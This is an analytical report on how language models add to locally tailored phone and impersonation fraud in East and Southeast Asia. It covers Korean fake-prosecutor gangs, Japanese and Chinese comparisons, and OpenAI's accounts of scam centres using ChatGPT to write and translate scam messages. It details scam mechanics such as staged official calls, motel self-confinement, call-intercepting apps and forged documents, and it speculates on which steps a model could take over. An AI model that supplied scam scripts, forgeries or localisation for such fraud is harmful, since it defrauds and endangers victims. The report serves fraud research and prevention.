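# What language models add to locally tailored fraud: voice phishing and impersonation scams in East and Southeast Asia

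## Locally tailored fraud and what it means for a model to add to it

A scam is a fraud in which the scammer persuades the victim to send money by telling a false story about who is asking and why. This distinguishes it from frauds such as copying a bank card, which take money without the owner's knowledge. The story has to convince the person who hears it, and one that works in Seoul may not work in Singapore. A caller who poses as a police officer must name a real force, talk the way its officers talk and make a plausible request. Localisation means fitting a scam to a locale, which is a place together with its language, institutions and social norms.

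Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do some of the work of tailoring fraud to a particular place. They write fluently in dozens of languages and can describe the courts, banks and tax offices of most countries. But criminals tailored fraud in this way long before such models existed, so the use of a model in a scam does not prove that it made any difference. East and Southeast Asia is a good region to look for a difference because large fraud gangs work there across many languages and legal systems.

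Voice phishing is telephone fraud in which the caller poses as someone the victim trusts or fears. An impersonation scam is any fraud in which the scammer poses as a real institution, official, company or relative, by phone or otherwise. In romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, the scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

### The steps of a scam

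Scammers first need people to contact, and names and phone numbers are cheap. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a worldwide study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), found a list of 100,000 German phone numbers on sale for as little as €5. Gangs reportedly search such lists for given names that have gone out of fashion, such as Sieglinde or Hubert, because people with those names are likely to be old.

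The scammer then applies emotional pressure or builds trust, depending on the scheme. A fake official creates urgency, and the victim pays, believing this will prevent prosecution or, as GI-TOC's *Scam Centres* (2026) notes, fraud. A fake lover or investment adviser spends weeks building trust. This takes far more labour than mass mailing but can be lucrative. GI-TOC cites an estimate that such personal scams brought in 14 times as much as simple online scams in Ukraine in 2024.

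Then the scammer takes the money by bank transfer, in cryptocurrency, or in cash that a courier collects. Investment scams often repeat this step, as the victim watches invented profits grow on a fake trading platform and sends more.

Last, the gang launders the money. It usually moves the money first into a mule account, which is a bank account or digital wallet in somebody else's name. Some Thais sell access to their accounts for 500 to 1,000 baht, Amerhauser and Goodwin report, and in Colombia the money rarely stays in one account for more than five minutes. The gang may then use it to buy cryptocurrency, or cars and jewellery for resale. A language model that can write to the victim still cannot supply a bank account opened by a real person.

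### The layers of localisation

Tailoring a scam starts with language. A gang that wants Thai victims needs a person or a model that can write Thai. It also needs the right dialect and register. Korean verb endings change with the speaker's relation to the listener, so a caller posing as a prosecutor gives himself away in a sentence if he uses the endings of close friends.

Institutions are the bodies that a victim knows and might obey. After fighting on the Thai–Cambodian border in December 2025, the Thai army showed visitors around abandoned scam buildings in O'Smach, Cambodia, that had rooms made to look like Singaporean and Australian police offices. Procedures are what those bodies normally do. A scammer posing as a bank clerk may recite an account number, address and date of birth, then ask the customer only to "confirm" one or two remaining details. This copies a routine the customer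 knows, because a real clerk already has the customer's file open.

Social norms govern which requests are acceptable and when. Many Chinese families give money at Lunar New Year, now often by phone, so a message about money from someone claiming to be a cousin looks more ordinary that week than it would in August.

Some of these layers are much easier to obtain than others. Anyone can look up the name of a ministry, but people mostly learn how its staff open a call, and what they would never ask for, by living in a place. Turkish gangs that defraud Germans hire people who have lived in Germany, and Amerhauser and Goodwin attribute the value of these recruits to their local knowledge as well as their German. Fluent text alone therefore doesn't show that a model can localise a scam.

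### The industry and its size

Organised telephone fraud in the region started in Taiwan. The Diplomat (2025), reviewing the book *Scam* by Ivan Franceschini, Ling Li and Mark Bo, traces it from Taiwanese phone gangs in the 1990s to mainland China and then, in the 2010s, to Southeast Asia. Diplomatic Courier's *An Emerging Global Security Threat* begins its account in 2000. Arrest figures are consistent with the business growing in Taiwan and then moving abroad. According to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Scam Artists Go Global* (2016), Taiwanese police made 3,200 fraud arrests in 2001, 31,000 in 2009 and 15,000 in 2014. In 2009 Taiwan and China agreed to fight crime jointly, and many groups moved abroad.

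They set up in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, where Chinese and Taiwanese syndicates had built casinos and online gambling businesses in border towns and special economic zones. When the COVID-19 pandemic emptied the casinos, the operators used their buildings and recruiters for online fraud. The result was the scam centre, a workplace organised for remote fraud. Some scam centres are flats with half a dozen workers, while the largest are walled compounds with their own dormitories, clinics and karaoke bars. KK Park in Myanmar held about 30,000 people in November 2024, before its near-total destruction. Franceschini said in an interview for the University of Melbourne that ethnic Chinese crime groups run most of the compounds, but he warned against treating the industry as a Chinese phenomenon. Local politicians, businessmen and armed groups protect the industry and share in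 the profits.

Many of the workers are captives. Recruiters advertise ordinary jobs abroad. When the workers arrive, managers take their passports, impose "fines" that become debts, and beat or torture people who miss their targets. Amerhauser and Goodwin write that more than 300,000 people from at least 75 countries have been trapped this way in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. That number is uncertain, because the UN human rights office cites estimates of at least 300,000 for everyone who works in Southeast Asian scam operations, including willing recruits. *Crime Justice Trends* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, repeats the UN human rights office's figure. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had earlier qualified an estimate of 100,000 trafficking victims in Cambodia with the words "if accurate", as The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s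 ‘Scamdemic’* (2023) reported. Recruiting from many countries also helps the centres tailor their fraud, because they can assign native speakers to Korean, Japanese, Thai or Indonesian victims.

Estimates of the money involved vary even more. Amerhauser and Goodwin put the proceeds of scams and fraud worldwide at more than US$1 trillion in 2024, almost 1% of world GDP. That figure covers every kind of scam, including fake web shops run by one person. The press release for their study, GI-TOC's *New report shows how scam centres have become a global phenomenon* (2026), attributes the full amount to scam centres, but the study does not.

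The trillion-dollar figure comes from a survey of 58,329 people by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), an anti-fraud body whose partners include Mastercard. GASA announced the results in *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024). Survey estimates like this multiply the share of respondents who lost money by the adult population and then by the average loss. GASA's *Measuring What Matters*, which explains the method for 2026, uses France as an example. Of 2,410 respondents, 129 had lost money, which scales up to about 2.9 million adults. At an average of €1,573 each, that gives an estimated total loss of roughly €4.6 billion.

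The average is the weak point in this estimate. If one of those 129 people had lost €200,000 more, the average would have risen by about €1,550 and the national total would have nearly doubled. For 2026, GASA therefore asked people who reported large losses to confirm them, and excluded losses above a year's household income unless the respondent could account for them.

Police figures avoid this problem but have a worse one, because they leave out most victims, who never go to the police. In GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026), a survey of 58,900 adults, 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year and only 3% had reported one to the authorities.

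The methods are so fragile that even the direction of change is uncertain. Feedzai's *5 Key Takeaways from the GASA Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) reports that GASA's worldwide estimate fell from US$1.03 trillion in 2024 to US$442 billion in 2025. For Asia, GASA (2024) gave US$688 billion, while its 2026 survey, using the stricter method, gave US$136.5 billion for 13 Asian markets. UNODC's estimates rose instead, from US$18–37 billion for East and Southeast Asia in 2023 (UNODC, 2024) to US$88.3–114.1 billion in 2025, according to The Standard's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to US$114 bn in 2025* (2026), though the later figure also includes Australia and New Zealand. The two bodies' latest figures are close enough that about US$100 billion a year is a reasonable working number for the region, but the growth rates are much less reliable.

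The same disagreement appears within the United States, which has good statistics. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) used a survey of more than 5,100 adults. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) started from reports to the FBI, scaled them up to account for victims who don't report, and included online crimes other than scams.

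### Uplift, and three ways a model could provide it

The Consumer Federation of America also attributed US$6.3 billion of the American losses to "AI-enabled" fraud. That total covers all the money criminals took with AI somewhere in the process, including any they would have taken without it. It therefore doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better a criminal does with a model than with the tools and labour otherwise available.

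Scammers can get quite a lot of help without a language model. Scam centres hire native speakers, language teachers and members of diasporas; Amerhauser and Goodwin quote a Russian job advertisement for workers in 12 languages, including Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. Raids on Southeast Asian compounds have turned up handbooks for romance scams, and other gangs buy ready-made scripts online. In 2014, Europol, the EU's police agency, already listed translation among the services on sale to criminals. Some gangs need very little. In Colombian prisons, where Amerhauser and Goodwin found no evidence of AI, inmates with smuggled phones and fake Facebook profiles contribute to networks whose ringleaders handle US$250,000 to US$500,000 a year.

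Suppose a gang in Cambodia writes to pensioners in Osaka. If it already employs Japanese speakers and has a tested script, a model that writes perfect Japanese may add nothing. If its staff speak only Mandarin and English, and the alternative is a clumsy translation program, the same messages from the same model could open a new line of business. The uplift, or what the model adds, therefore depends on the situation. Locale-specific uplift is the uplift in one locale and how it differs from the uplift in a reference locale. Measuring it requires a formula and a carefully chosen comparison group.

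A model could help scammers in three ways, which show up in different measurements. The most obvious is better text, which lets the same worker convince more of the same victims. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), Julia Dickson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that scammers use language models to write authentic-sounding messages even in languages they may not speak fluently. Better text should raise the compliance rate, the share of people who do, or say they would do, what the scammer asks.

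A model can cut a gang's labour costs without changing the compliance rate. If it persuades as well as a human but lets one worker hold ten conversations instead of two, an experiment on persuasion will find no effect even though the gang's costs fall sharply. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that worked with the Associated Press, examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One program manages chats across 15 platforms and generates automatic replies. How much money that saves depends on what the labour cost before. Nigerian scammers may keep 40% of what they take, whereas a captive in a compound earns little or nothing, so automation would probably save more per worker in Nigeria. But a compound also has to pay to house and guard its captives and to bribe officials, which may narrow the difference.

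The third way a model can add to fraud is by letting a gang operate in places where it previously could not. C4ADS also found a translation tool, KT Smart Translation, that combines four services powered by language models and covers more than 100 languages. The uplift here could be very large, because the comparison is with no scam at all. It could also be zero, because besides translation the gang still needs phone numbers that look local, accounts that can receive the money and some idea of what the victims expect.

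News reports often use "AI scams" to cover language models, voice cloning and face swapping. Language models produce text. Voice cloning imitates the sound of a particular person, such as a grandchild or a minister. Face swapping puts another face on a speaker in video, so that, in Dickson's example, a man can become "a beautiful woman". Voice cloning doesn't supply the script, so a caller with the right accent may still ask for something that no Korean prosecutor would. Gangs can also combine the tools, using a language model to write each reply and a speech program to read it out, which makes it harder to tell which tool fooled the victim. A rise in fake video calls is not, by itself, evidence about what language models add to fraud.

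## How phone gangs impersonate officials in South Korea, with Japan and China for comparison

Most of the money that South Koreans lose to voice phishing goes to callers who pose as prosecutors, police officers or staff of the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), the financial regulator. Hwang Seong-hyun, a professor of police studies, reports in The Korea Daily's *Voice Phishing Prevention* (2026) that such cases rose from 3,384 in 2016 to 13,323 in 2025, when they made up 78.6% of voice-phishing losses. That works out at about 74 million won (US$52,000) a case. As far as the case reports show, human callers took that money, so their methods are the baseline that a language model would have to improve on.

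### Two cases from August 2026

North Chungcheong provincial police arrested ten members of a Cambodia-based gang that phoned Koreans living abroad. The gang posed first as consulate staff, then as a prosecutor and finally as an FSS employee. It told people that they were involved in a drug crime and that officials had to check their money for illegal funds. The gang took 12.3 billion won, according to 서울신문's *“마약범죄 연루”…재외동포 속여 123억 가로챈 보이스피싱 일당 구속* (2026), a report in the daily Seoul Shinmun.

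The order of the calls makes the story more believable. A Korean in Toronto has no reason to expect a call from a prosecutor in Seoul, but does hear from the consulate about passports and family papers. Once "the consulate" has broken the news, a call from a prosecutor seems natural. The drug story also suits Koreans overseas because South Korean criminal law applies to citizens abroad. A Korean who smokes cannabis legally in Canada can face charges at home, and Korean embassies warn travellers about this. The fake FSS employee then moves the conversation from the accusation to the victim's money. Whoever wrote this story knew what consulates do, which crimes worry Koreans abroad and which agency deals with bank accounts. None of this is secret, but a foreign manager might not think of it without help.

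A week later the Seoul police described a gang that had worked from Bangkok. Its members posed as a prosecution investigator (a civil servant under a prosecutor), a prosecutor and an FSS employee, and took about 6.7 billion won from 68 people. According to 서울신문's *모텔 가두고 “신체검사”라며 나체사진 요구…67억 뜯은 보이스피싱 조직* (2026), they had each victim stay alone in a motel and showed them a forged detention warrant and a form for a "physical examination". They used the form to force victims to take nude photographs of themselves. ThreatCluster's *Police Bust Major Phishing Ring Extorting Victims in South Korea*, a machine-made digest of a newspaper report, places the calls between May and December 2025.

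The gang called the payment a deposit to settle the case, according to 이데일리's *"검사 말 믿고 모텔서 벗었는데…" 67억 뜯은 피싱범* (2026). Defendants in Korea can deposit money for the injured party in the hope of a lighter sentence, but they pay it to a court deposit office, and no prosecutor collects it by phone. Few people who have never stood trial would know that. The physical examination also imitated a real procedure, the examination of new inmates, but that makes no sense outside a detention centre.

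Other gangs impersonated much the same officials. *피해자 '셀프 감금' 81억 뜯은 베트남 거점 피싱조직…54명 무더기 체포* (서울신문, 2026) reports that one in Ho Chi Minh City used a court clerk instead of the consulate, but kept the prosecutor and the FSS. *동남아시아 거쳐 카자흐스탄까지…한국인 스캠 조직 19명 무더기 검거* (박, 2026) describes another gang, which moved from Cambodia to Vietnam and then, in April 2026, to Kazakhstan as police pressure grew. Its members posed as the FSS, prosecutors and courts, and split the work by stage, with some looking for targets, some playing the officials and others collecting the money. In most of these stories, a minor official brings bad news, a prosecutor frightens the victim and a regulator offers a way out. Each caller also backs up the one before, so a victim who doubts the clerk hears the same case number, or at least the same story, from somebody more senior.

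Two larger frauds followed the same pattern. In January 2026, police in Phnom Penh arrested 26 people who had posed as prosecutors and financial officials and sexually exploited Korean women, according to The Standard's *South Korea Cambodia crack down on scam ring accused of sexual exploitation*. A gang in China took about 10 billion won, mostly from people in their sixties and older, according to The Korea Times' *Police bust China-based phishing ring with local police* (2026).

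| Where the gang worked | Victims | Taken (won) | Average per victim (won) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phnom Penh | 165 | 26.7 billion | 162 million | The Standard |
| Bangkok | 68 | 6.7 billion | 99 million | 서울신문 |
| China | 118 | 10 billion | 85 million | The Korea Times |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 110 | 8.1 billion | 74 million | 서울신문 |

These are counts of known victims, and they tend to grow. When the police announced the Kazakhstan arrests on 5 August, they reported 16 victims and losses of about 600 million won. Two weeks later the count was about 100 victims and 5.8 billion won (오 2026, *“일단 모텔로 가세요”…58억 뜯은 ‘셀프감금’ 보이스피싱 조직*). The averages are more informative than the totals, because a gang that takes 70 to 160 million won from each victim can pay several people to spend days on one person, so cheap labour matters less than in mass mailing.

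### Papers, props and office hours

The fullest description of such an office is in Thairath Online's *Cybercrime Division Busts South Korean Call Center Gang Renting Luxury Home* (2026). On or shortly before 8 September 2026, Thai police raided a rented luxury house in Samut Prakan, next to Bangkok. They found 51 internet phones, 20 mobile phones, scripts on screens and on paper, forged letters from South Korean prosecutors, and the names and numbers of more than 1,000 South Koreans. After raids in Bangkok and Pattaya in December 2025, police had displayed similar items, including fake prosecutor identity cards, from two condominiums with about 20 desks, according to The Thaiger's *17 South Korean and Chinese scammers arrested in Bangkok and Pattaya*.

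The Samut Prakan gang adapted its working hours to Korea, which is two hours ahead of Thailand. It worked from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m. on weekdays, so victims got the calls between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. Korean time. Thairath Online says this was to match official hours. The gang may also have had banks in mind, since Korean branches close at 4 p.m., long before government offices do.

Gangs have to update their pretexts more often than details such as office hours, because public warnings make a pretext less effective. Police on the island of Jeju found callers using two new ones in the first five months of 2026. One concerned the issue of a resident-registration certificate, which lists the members of a household and which Koreans need for loans and many other purposes. The other was an offer of government-backed loans. 서울신문's *검찰 사칭 “계좌가 마약사건 연루” 신종수법 교묘… 보이스피싱 피해자 61.3% ‘50대 이상’* (2026) also reports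 that cases on the island fell sharply, though the average loss to callers posing as officials rose.

Gangs apparently get many of their ideas from each other. Before the Bangkok gang used the nude "examination", another group based in Thailand had posed as investigators and demanded nude videos from women as a "body search" connected with an arrest warrant, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Apprehend Ringleaders of Two Scam Organizations Based in Cambodia and Thailand*. That group took only about 100 million won. The Phnom Penh gang combined the same kind of impersonation with sexual exploitation on a far larger scale. Members may have changed gangs, or someone may have passed on a script. Either way, a gang can get a tested, fully localised story without writing it, so a tool that mainly writes such stories is less useful to it.

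### Why the threat works and why victims keep quiet

Prosecutors in South Korea have unusual powers. Under the constitution, a judge can issue an arrest warrant only when a prosecutor requests it, and for decades prosecutors also ran their own investigations, including those that sent former presidents to prison. A call from a prosecutor therefore suggests that the matter is already serious. Callers usually say that criminals have used the victim's bank account. This frightens even innocent people, because lending an account to someone else is a crime in South Korea and people whose accounts turn up in fraud cases have to explain themselves.

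Hwang argues that these calls work more by controlling the conditions under which the victim decides than by giving false information. The caller says that arrest is imminent, which leaves the victim no time to think, and forbids the victim to tell family. The demand for secrecy sounds reasonable because real investigations are confidential, but the legal duty of secrecy binds officials, and suspects may talk to a spouse or a lawyer. Obeying it stops the victim from consulting the person most likely to say that the call is a scam. It also makes the victim less likely to alert bank clerks, who ask customers about large withdrawals and call the police if the answers worry them.

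Gangs isolate victims further by having them check into a motel alone, stay on the phone and cut off contact with everyone else, though no one guards them. Korean police and newspapers call this "self-confinement". The Bangkok, Ho Chi Minh City, Kazakhstan and Phnom Penh gangs all used it. Asia Business Daily (2026) reported a briefing at which the presidential office's spokesperson said the Phnom Penh gang first convinced victims that they had a part in a crime and then isolated them in lodgings. Motels work well for this because they are cheap and common in Korean towns and their staff ask few questions. A gang using this method in another country would need to find an equivalent.

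Some gangs prepare for victims who try to check the story by tricking them into installing an app that intercepts calls to financial institutions. A victim who looks up the bank's real number and calls it then reaches the gang. Hwang's advice to hang up and ring the official number is sound, but it can fail on a phone that the gang already controls. 서울신문's *“계좌가 범죄 연루”…경찰 사칭해 100억 뜯은 보이스피싱* (2026), about the gang in China, also has "malicious app" among its tags.

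The harm can go well beyond money. In 2020 a young jobseeker killed himself after a long call from a man posing as "Prosecutor Kim Min-su". In September 2026 the Busan police announced that they had caught the leader of the gang, which worked from China and used forged official papers. They arrested 67 people in all, including suppliers of bank accounts, over the theft of 5 billion won from 250 victims, according to 서울신문's *취준생 죽음 내몬 ‘검사 김민수’ 사칭 조직 총책 잡혔다* (2026). That is an average of 20 million won per victim, much less than the gangs in the table took. Someone applying for jobs may fear a criminal record as much as the loss of his savings.

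This explanation is plausible, but it rests on what victims told the police and on the judgement of people like Hwang. Nobody in these cases tested it against a comparison group. The police also see only the people who paid. A list of 1,000 names in a villa doesn't give a compliance rate, because it doesn't show how many of those people the gang called or how many hung up.

### From accented callers to recruited Koreans

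In the early years of Korean voice phishing, from about 2006, many callers were ethnic Koreans from north-eastern China. They spoke Korean as a first language, but with a regional accent and vocabulary that a prosecutor from Seoul would not use. The accent became so familiar that in 2013 the television comedy show *Gag Concert* ran a regular sketch about a phishing office whose callers could not hide it. The sketch is good evidence that the public recognised the accent as a sign of fraud, but it does not show how many frauds this prevented.

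A Korean-Chinese accent was always a crude sign of fraud. Several hundred thousand ethnic Koreans from China live in South Korea, and some of them make phone calls for a living, so anyone who hangs up on callers with the accent will reject some legitimate calls. People who expect scammers to have the accent may also trust a caller who lacks it.

Gangs removed the sign by hiring South Koreans. The best evidence comes from the prosecution of the Longge Company, a gang in the Thai resort of Pattaya named after its Chinese boss and run by four senior figures, all Chinese. According to prosecutors, recruiters promised South Koreans large earnings and a luxury villa for work in a voice-phishing call centre. When the recruits arrived, the bosses took their passports and forced them to work. The gang ran romance scams, impersonated investigators, offered bogus compensation to lottery players and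 placed orders in the name of soldiers, taking 15.1 billion won from 705 people in 2025. 박 (2026), in *여성 사칭해 "라이브 방송 보라"…151억 뜯은 피싱 조직원 추가 기소*, reports that courts gave 21 members between five and a half and thirteen years in prison, and 15 of those sentences are final.

If prosecutors are right about the offer, the recruits knew that the job was criminal, unlike people trafficked after answering advertisements for ordinary office work. They then found that they could not leave. Prosecutors called them expendable, and the courts evidently did not treat coercion as an excuse.

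Other arrests show a similar mixture of nationalities. The police in Samut Prakan detained 12 South Koreans and one Chinese national, which The Korea Times' *12 Koreans arrested in Thailand over alleged voice phishing operation* (2026) confirms, citing the foreign ministry in Seoul. The joint police team in China caught six Koreans and four Chinese, and the Kazakhstan gang had a Chinese boss and two managers who stayed in China. None of these reports says explicitly that the bosses hired Koreans for their accent. But the victims were all Korean, and a Chinese boss who wanted only cheap labour would be unlikely to fly people in from one of Asia's richer countries. The leader of the Bangkok gang, though, was a 29-year-old South Korean, according to ThreatCluster.

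A manager who hires native Korean speakers gets both the language and much of the institutional knowledge, because they have applied for resident-registration certificates, waited at bank counters and heard how civil servants talk. But the gang has to recruit these workers, fly them in, house them and watch them, and any of them can later give evidence. Replacing them would save a Korean-speaking gang money and reduce its risk.

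### AI in the Korean cases

The clearest use of AI in a Korean case of this period was in a romance scam, not in the impersonation of officials. Connor (2026), in *South Korea brings home 73 scam suspects from Cambodia*, reports that the suspects South Korea flew home in January 2026 included a couple accused of using deepfakes in a romance scam worth 12 billion won. A deepfake changes the face or voice, so the case offers little evidence about language models. Hwang mentions that synthetic voices have recently helped people impersonate relatives and officials, but cites no case.

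Police reports on the official-impersonation cases list scripts, phones, name lists and forged documents, but the gangs may also have used chatbots. Officers at press conferences display physical evidence, and a printed script looks the same whether a person or a model drafted it. The Thai police planned to examine the computers from Samut Prakan, and any chat histories on them would show whether that gang used a chatbot. Until investigators publish such findings, the fair reading is that the method works without AI and that the extent of the gangs' current AI use is unknown.

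### The same call in Japan and mainland China

Fake officials are at least as big a problem in Japan. The National Police Agency counted 4,737 fake-police cases in the first half of 2025, with losses of about 38.9 billion yen, almost two-thirds of all losses to what the agency calls special fraud. The average loss was about 8.2 million yen (US$55,000), very close to the Korean figure. The typical victims of Japanese phone fraud had been old people, usually tricked by a call from a "son" in trouble. In the fake-police cases, people in their thirties accounted for the most cases, probably because the callers ring mobile phones and take payment through banking apps.

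China's figures are harder to compare because they cover all types of telephone and online fraud and count solved cases instead of reported ones. The Ministry of Public Security reported that police solved 294,000 such cases in 2024. The ministry lists the impersonation of police, prosecutors and courts among the ten most common types, well behind fake jobs that promise commissions for online tasks. Still, individual losses can be very large. In 2016, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing lost 17.6 million yuan to callers posing as such officials.

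| | South Korea | Japan | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who often calls first | Court clerk, consulate or prosecution investigator | Phone company or police from another prefecture | Phone company, courier firm or local police |
| Who makes the threat | Prosecutor | Police detective | Public-security officer, sometimes followed by a prosecutor |
| Typical paper or prop | Detention warrant, prosecutor's letter | Arrest warrant and police badge on a video call | Wanted notice with the victim's photo and identity number |
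| Reason for the payment | Deposit, or a check for illegal funds | Check of bank accounts or banknotes | Transfer to a "safe account" |

The story hardly changes from country to country. The caller says somebody has used the victim's name, phone or bank account in a crime, which makes the victim a suspect. The caller promises that cooperating will clear him quickly, tells him to keep it secret, and then has him move money as part of this. An innocent person has good reason to go along, since he expects the check to prove him right.

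The law behind the threat of arrest differs between the three countries. In South Korea, the police need a prosecutor to obtain a warrant, so a caller posing as a prosecutor appears to control whether the victim is jailed. In Japan, police officers above a certain rank can apply to a judge themselves, so a caller posing as a detective is frightening enough without a prosecutor. In mainland China, the police can detain a suspect on their own authority, but a formal arrest needs a prosecutor's approval. A gang that used its Korean script word for word in Japan would be impersonating the wrong official.

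Callers also have to adapt smaller details to each country. Each Japanese prefecture has its own police force, so callers often claim to belong to a distant one and ask the victim to come in at once. When the victim can't, they have an excuse to conduct the interview by video. Many Japanese police stations have phone numbers ending in 0110, and in 2025 the police warned that scammers were displaying such numbers. In China, the 18-digit identity number links a person's phone contract, bank accounts and train tickets, so a caller who reads it out seems to have access to state records. Gangs usually get the number from leaked data.

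The Taiwanese gangs that first called mainland China spoke Mandarin, but their accent and official vocabulary differed from their victims', which caused them trouble. Mainlanders call the police "public security", for example, a term Taiwan's police don't use for themselves. Callers from north-eastern China had the same problem in South Korea, despite being fluent in Korean.

### Which steps a language model could take over

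Writing is the easiest part of the scam to hand over to a language model. A current model could draft the story, adapt it from Korean to Japanese law, replace an overused pretext, and help a Chinese manager follow what his Korean staff are saying. A gang that already has Korean staff and a script that has just brought in several billion won would gain little from this, but one that wants to enter Japan could gain a good deal, since a model can explain differences like those between the warrants compared above in a minute.

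Keeping a script up to date is hard when institutions change. In October 2026 South Korea replaced its prosecution service with a new prosecution office, the 공소청, and moved major investigations from prosecutors to a separate agency. The Longge indictments of that autumn use the new name. A script in which a prosecutor is investigating the victim's account is therefore out of date. A model relying on older training data would make this mistake unless it searched the web, in which case it would probably get the procedure right. Victims may not notice the error, because most of them learnt what a prosecutor does over decades and from television.

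A language model could partly play the officials on the phone. It can produce the words, but a live call also needs speech that sounds right and responds without odd pauses, and an experiment with synthetic voices is better evidence on that than any arrest report. Holding someone in a motel for days is harder still, because the caller has to notice when the victim wavers, invent an answer to a question about a real court and stay in character through the night. A model has the advantage of not tiring, but it may also confidently give a wrong street address for the prosecutors' office.

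Language models can help with part of the forgery. They can write the text of a warrant, and image tools can supply the seal. Models are also good at writing software such as the app that intercepts calls, but the victim still has to install it, which the phone's maker and network try to prevent.

Gangs need people to take the money, and those who collect it in person risk arrest. Korean police uncovered an investment scam and a group of fake prosecutors together. In the investment scam, gang members met victims near their homes, showed them forged certificates and collected 385 million won in cash from five people, according to Asia Business Daily.

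The gangs also need other people's bank accounts, and they go to great lengths to get them. One ring lured account holders to Cambodia and locked them up, presumably to stop them from blocking or emptying the accounts. It passed the accounts on to phone gangs, Herald Business reports. Seoul police arrested 20 people over the scheme, including nine of the account holders. Another gang, in a Pattaya resort, extracted account details from users of gambling sites and used the accounts to defraud small businesses while posing as public institutions, according to 최 (2026), in *계좌는 도박 피해자에게, 돈은 영세업체에서…'태국 노쇼 사기단' 검거*. If accounts are this scarce, a gang that doubled its output of convincing calls might not have enough accounts to receive the money.

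South Koreans are wary of calls from abroad and from internet phones, so gangs also use repeaters inside the country that make an overseas call show up as an ordinary Korean number. One ring that police broke up in 2024 ran 580 of them, according to Daum News' *Police catch 27 members of voice phishing, drug trafficking crime ring*. Police could find these repeaters because each was a physical device in a room in South Korea, with a power supply and a person to look after it.

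## Chatbot use in scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar

The company that runs a chatbot can see what a scam gang typed into it, whereas police who raid a phone gang find handsets and printed scripts. Since February 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published accounts of scam operations it found and banned among its users. Many of these operations appear to have worked from Cambodia, and at least one from Myanmar. The accounts describe in some detail which parts of a scam the workers used a language model for.

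### Date Bait, a fake dating club for Indonesian men

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the fullest description of a single case, which the company calls Date Bait. The gang very likely worked from Cambodia. Its supervisors spoke Chinese, its workers spoke Indonesian, and its victims were men in Indonesia. It used a cluster of ordinary ChatGPT accounts and one API account, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model automatically. At least one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

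The gang's workers first had ChatGPT write promotional texts and design a logo for a high-end dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They ran the texts as paid adverts on social media, and relied on the social media company's advertising system, rather than ChatGPT, to find Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.

A man who followed the advert reached a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. Without needing a worker at a keyboard, it asked him to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a promotional code and a tracking link.

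On Telegram, an automated system and workers using ChatGPT shared the role of receptionist. The conversation became more sexual, and the receptionist invited the man to join a dating platform. There he saw profiles of women and a stream of AI-written announcements congratulating invented customers on their prizes. Then a worker playing a "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the man to complete "tasks", each more expensive than the last, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The gang had borrowed this part from the task scam, in which victims do trivial online work and then have to pay to unlock their supposed earnings.

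The gang called the last stage the "kill", in which the victim was asked for a larger payment to cover an invented fee. In one letter that a scammer shared with ChatGPT, the gang demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a supposed data-processing error and promised a bonus in return. OpenAI converts this to US$12,000, but at the exchange rate of early 2026 it was about US$1,200. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, the workers blocked him and marked the case closed.

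| Stage | What the model did | What people and other services did |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts | Wrote the texts, designed the logo | Paid for the adverts, chose the audience |
| First chat | Automated the receptionist | Wrote its instructions |
| Telegram and dating platform | Wrote and translated messages, automated part of the chat, wrote fake announcements | Played the mentors, collected payments through banks and digital wallets |
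| The "kill" | Unclear, though workers pasted in messages and at least one letter | Set the sum, collected it, blocked the victim |
| Office work | Translated between supervisors and workers, wrote daily reports, analysed accounts, helped with the website | Ran the departments, estimated what each victim could pay |

ChatGPT's help with office work may have been as useful to the gang as its help with flirting. It produced status reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the scammers' estimate of his "kill" value in rupiah. It also translated messages between staff. Together, the reports and translations let Chinese-speaking managers run a team of Indonesian-speaking scammers without an interpreter.

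Date Bait needed much less local knowledge than a call from a fake Korean prosecutor. Most people have some idea of how a prosecutor behaves, but the gang could make up the procedures of its fictitious dating club. It still needed natural Indonesian and a way to take payments from Indonesian banks and wallets. Shame probably helped keep victims quiet. Under the criminal code that took effect in January 2026, sex outside marriage is an offence in Indonesia if a spouse, parent or child complains, and a man who thought he was paying for an escort has little reason to tell the police.

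The sums were small compared with those in the Korean cases. OpenAI thinks the gang likely defrauded hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' messages suggest it took thousands of dollars a day. If that meant 300 victims a month and US$3,000 a day, the average victim lost about US$300. That is too little to justify spending days on one victim, so an automated receptionist is more useful to this gang than to the gangs that keep Korean victims in motels.

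### Fake American lawyers and police fines

A second gang, which the same OpenAI report calls False Witness, also very likely worked from Cambodia, but it imitated real institutions. It approached fraud victims and offered to recover their money. Its members posed as lawyers at six or more invented firms, impersonated real American attorneys and ran a copy of the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes Americans' reports of online fraud. Anyone who clicked to file a complaint on the fake site was sent to an impersonator on Telegram.

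Workers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for American English or the style of a lawyer. They also had it forge attorney registration records, bar association membership cards and confidentiality agreements. The agreements were meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. A fake Korean prosecutor does this by ordering the victim to tell nobody, but a lawyer can't give a client orders, so a confidentiality agreement fits the role better.

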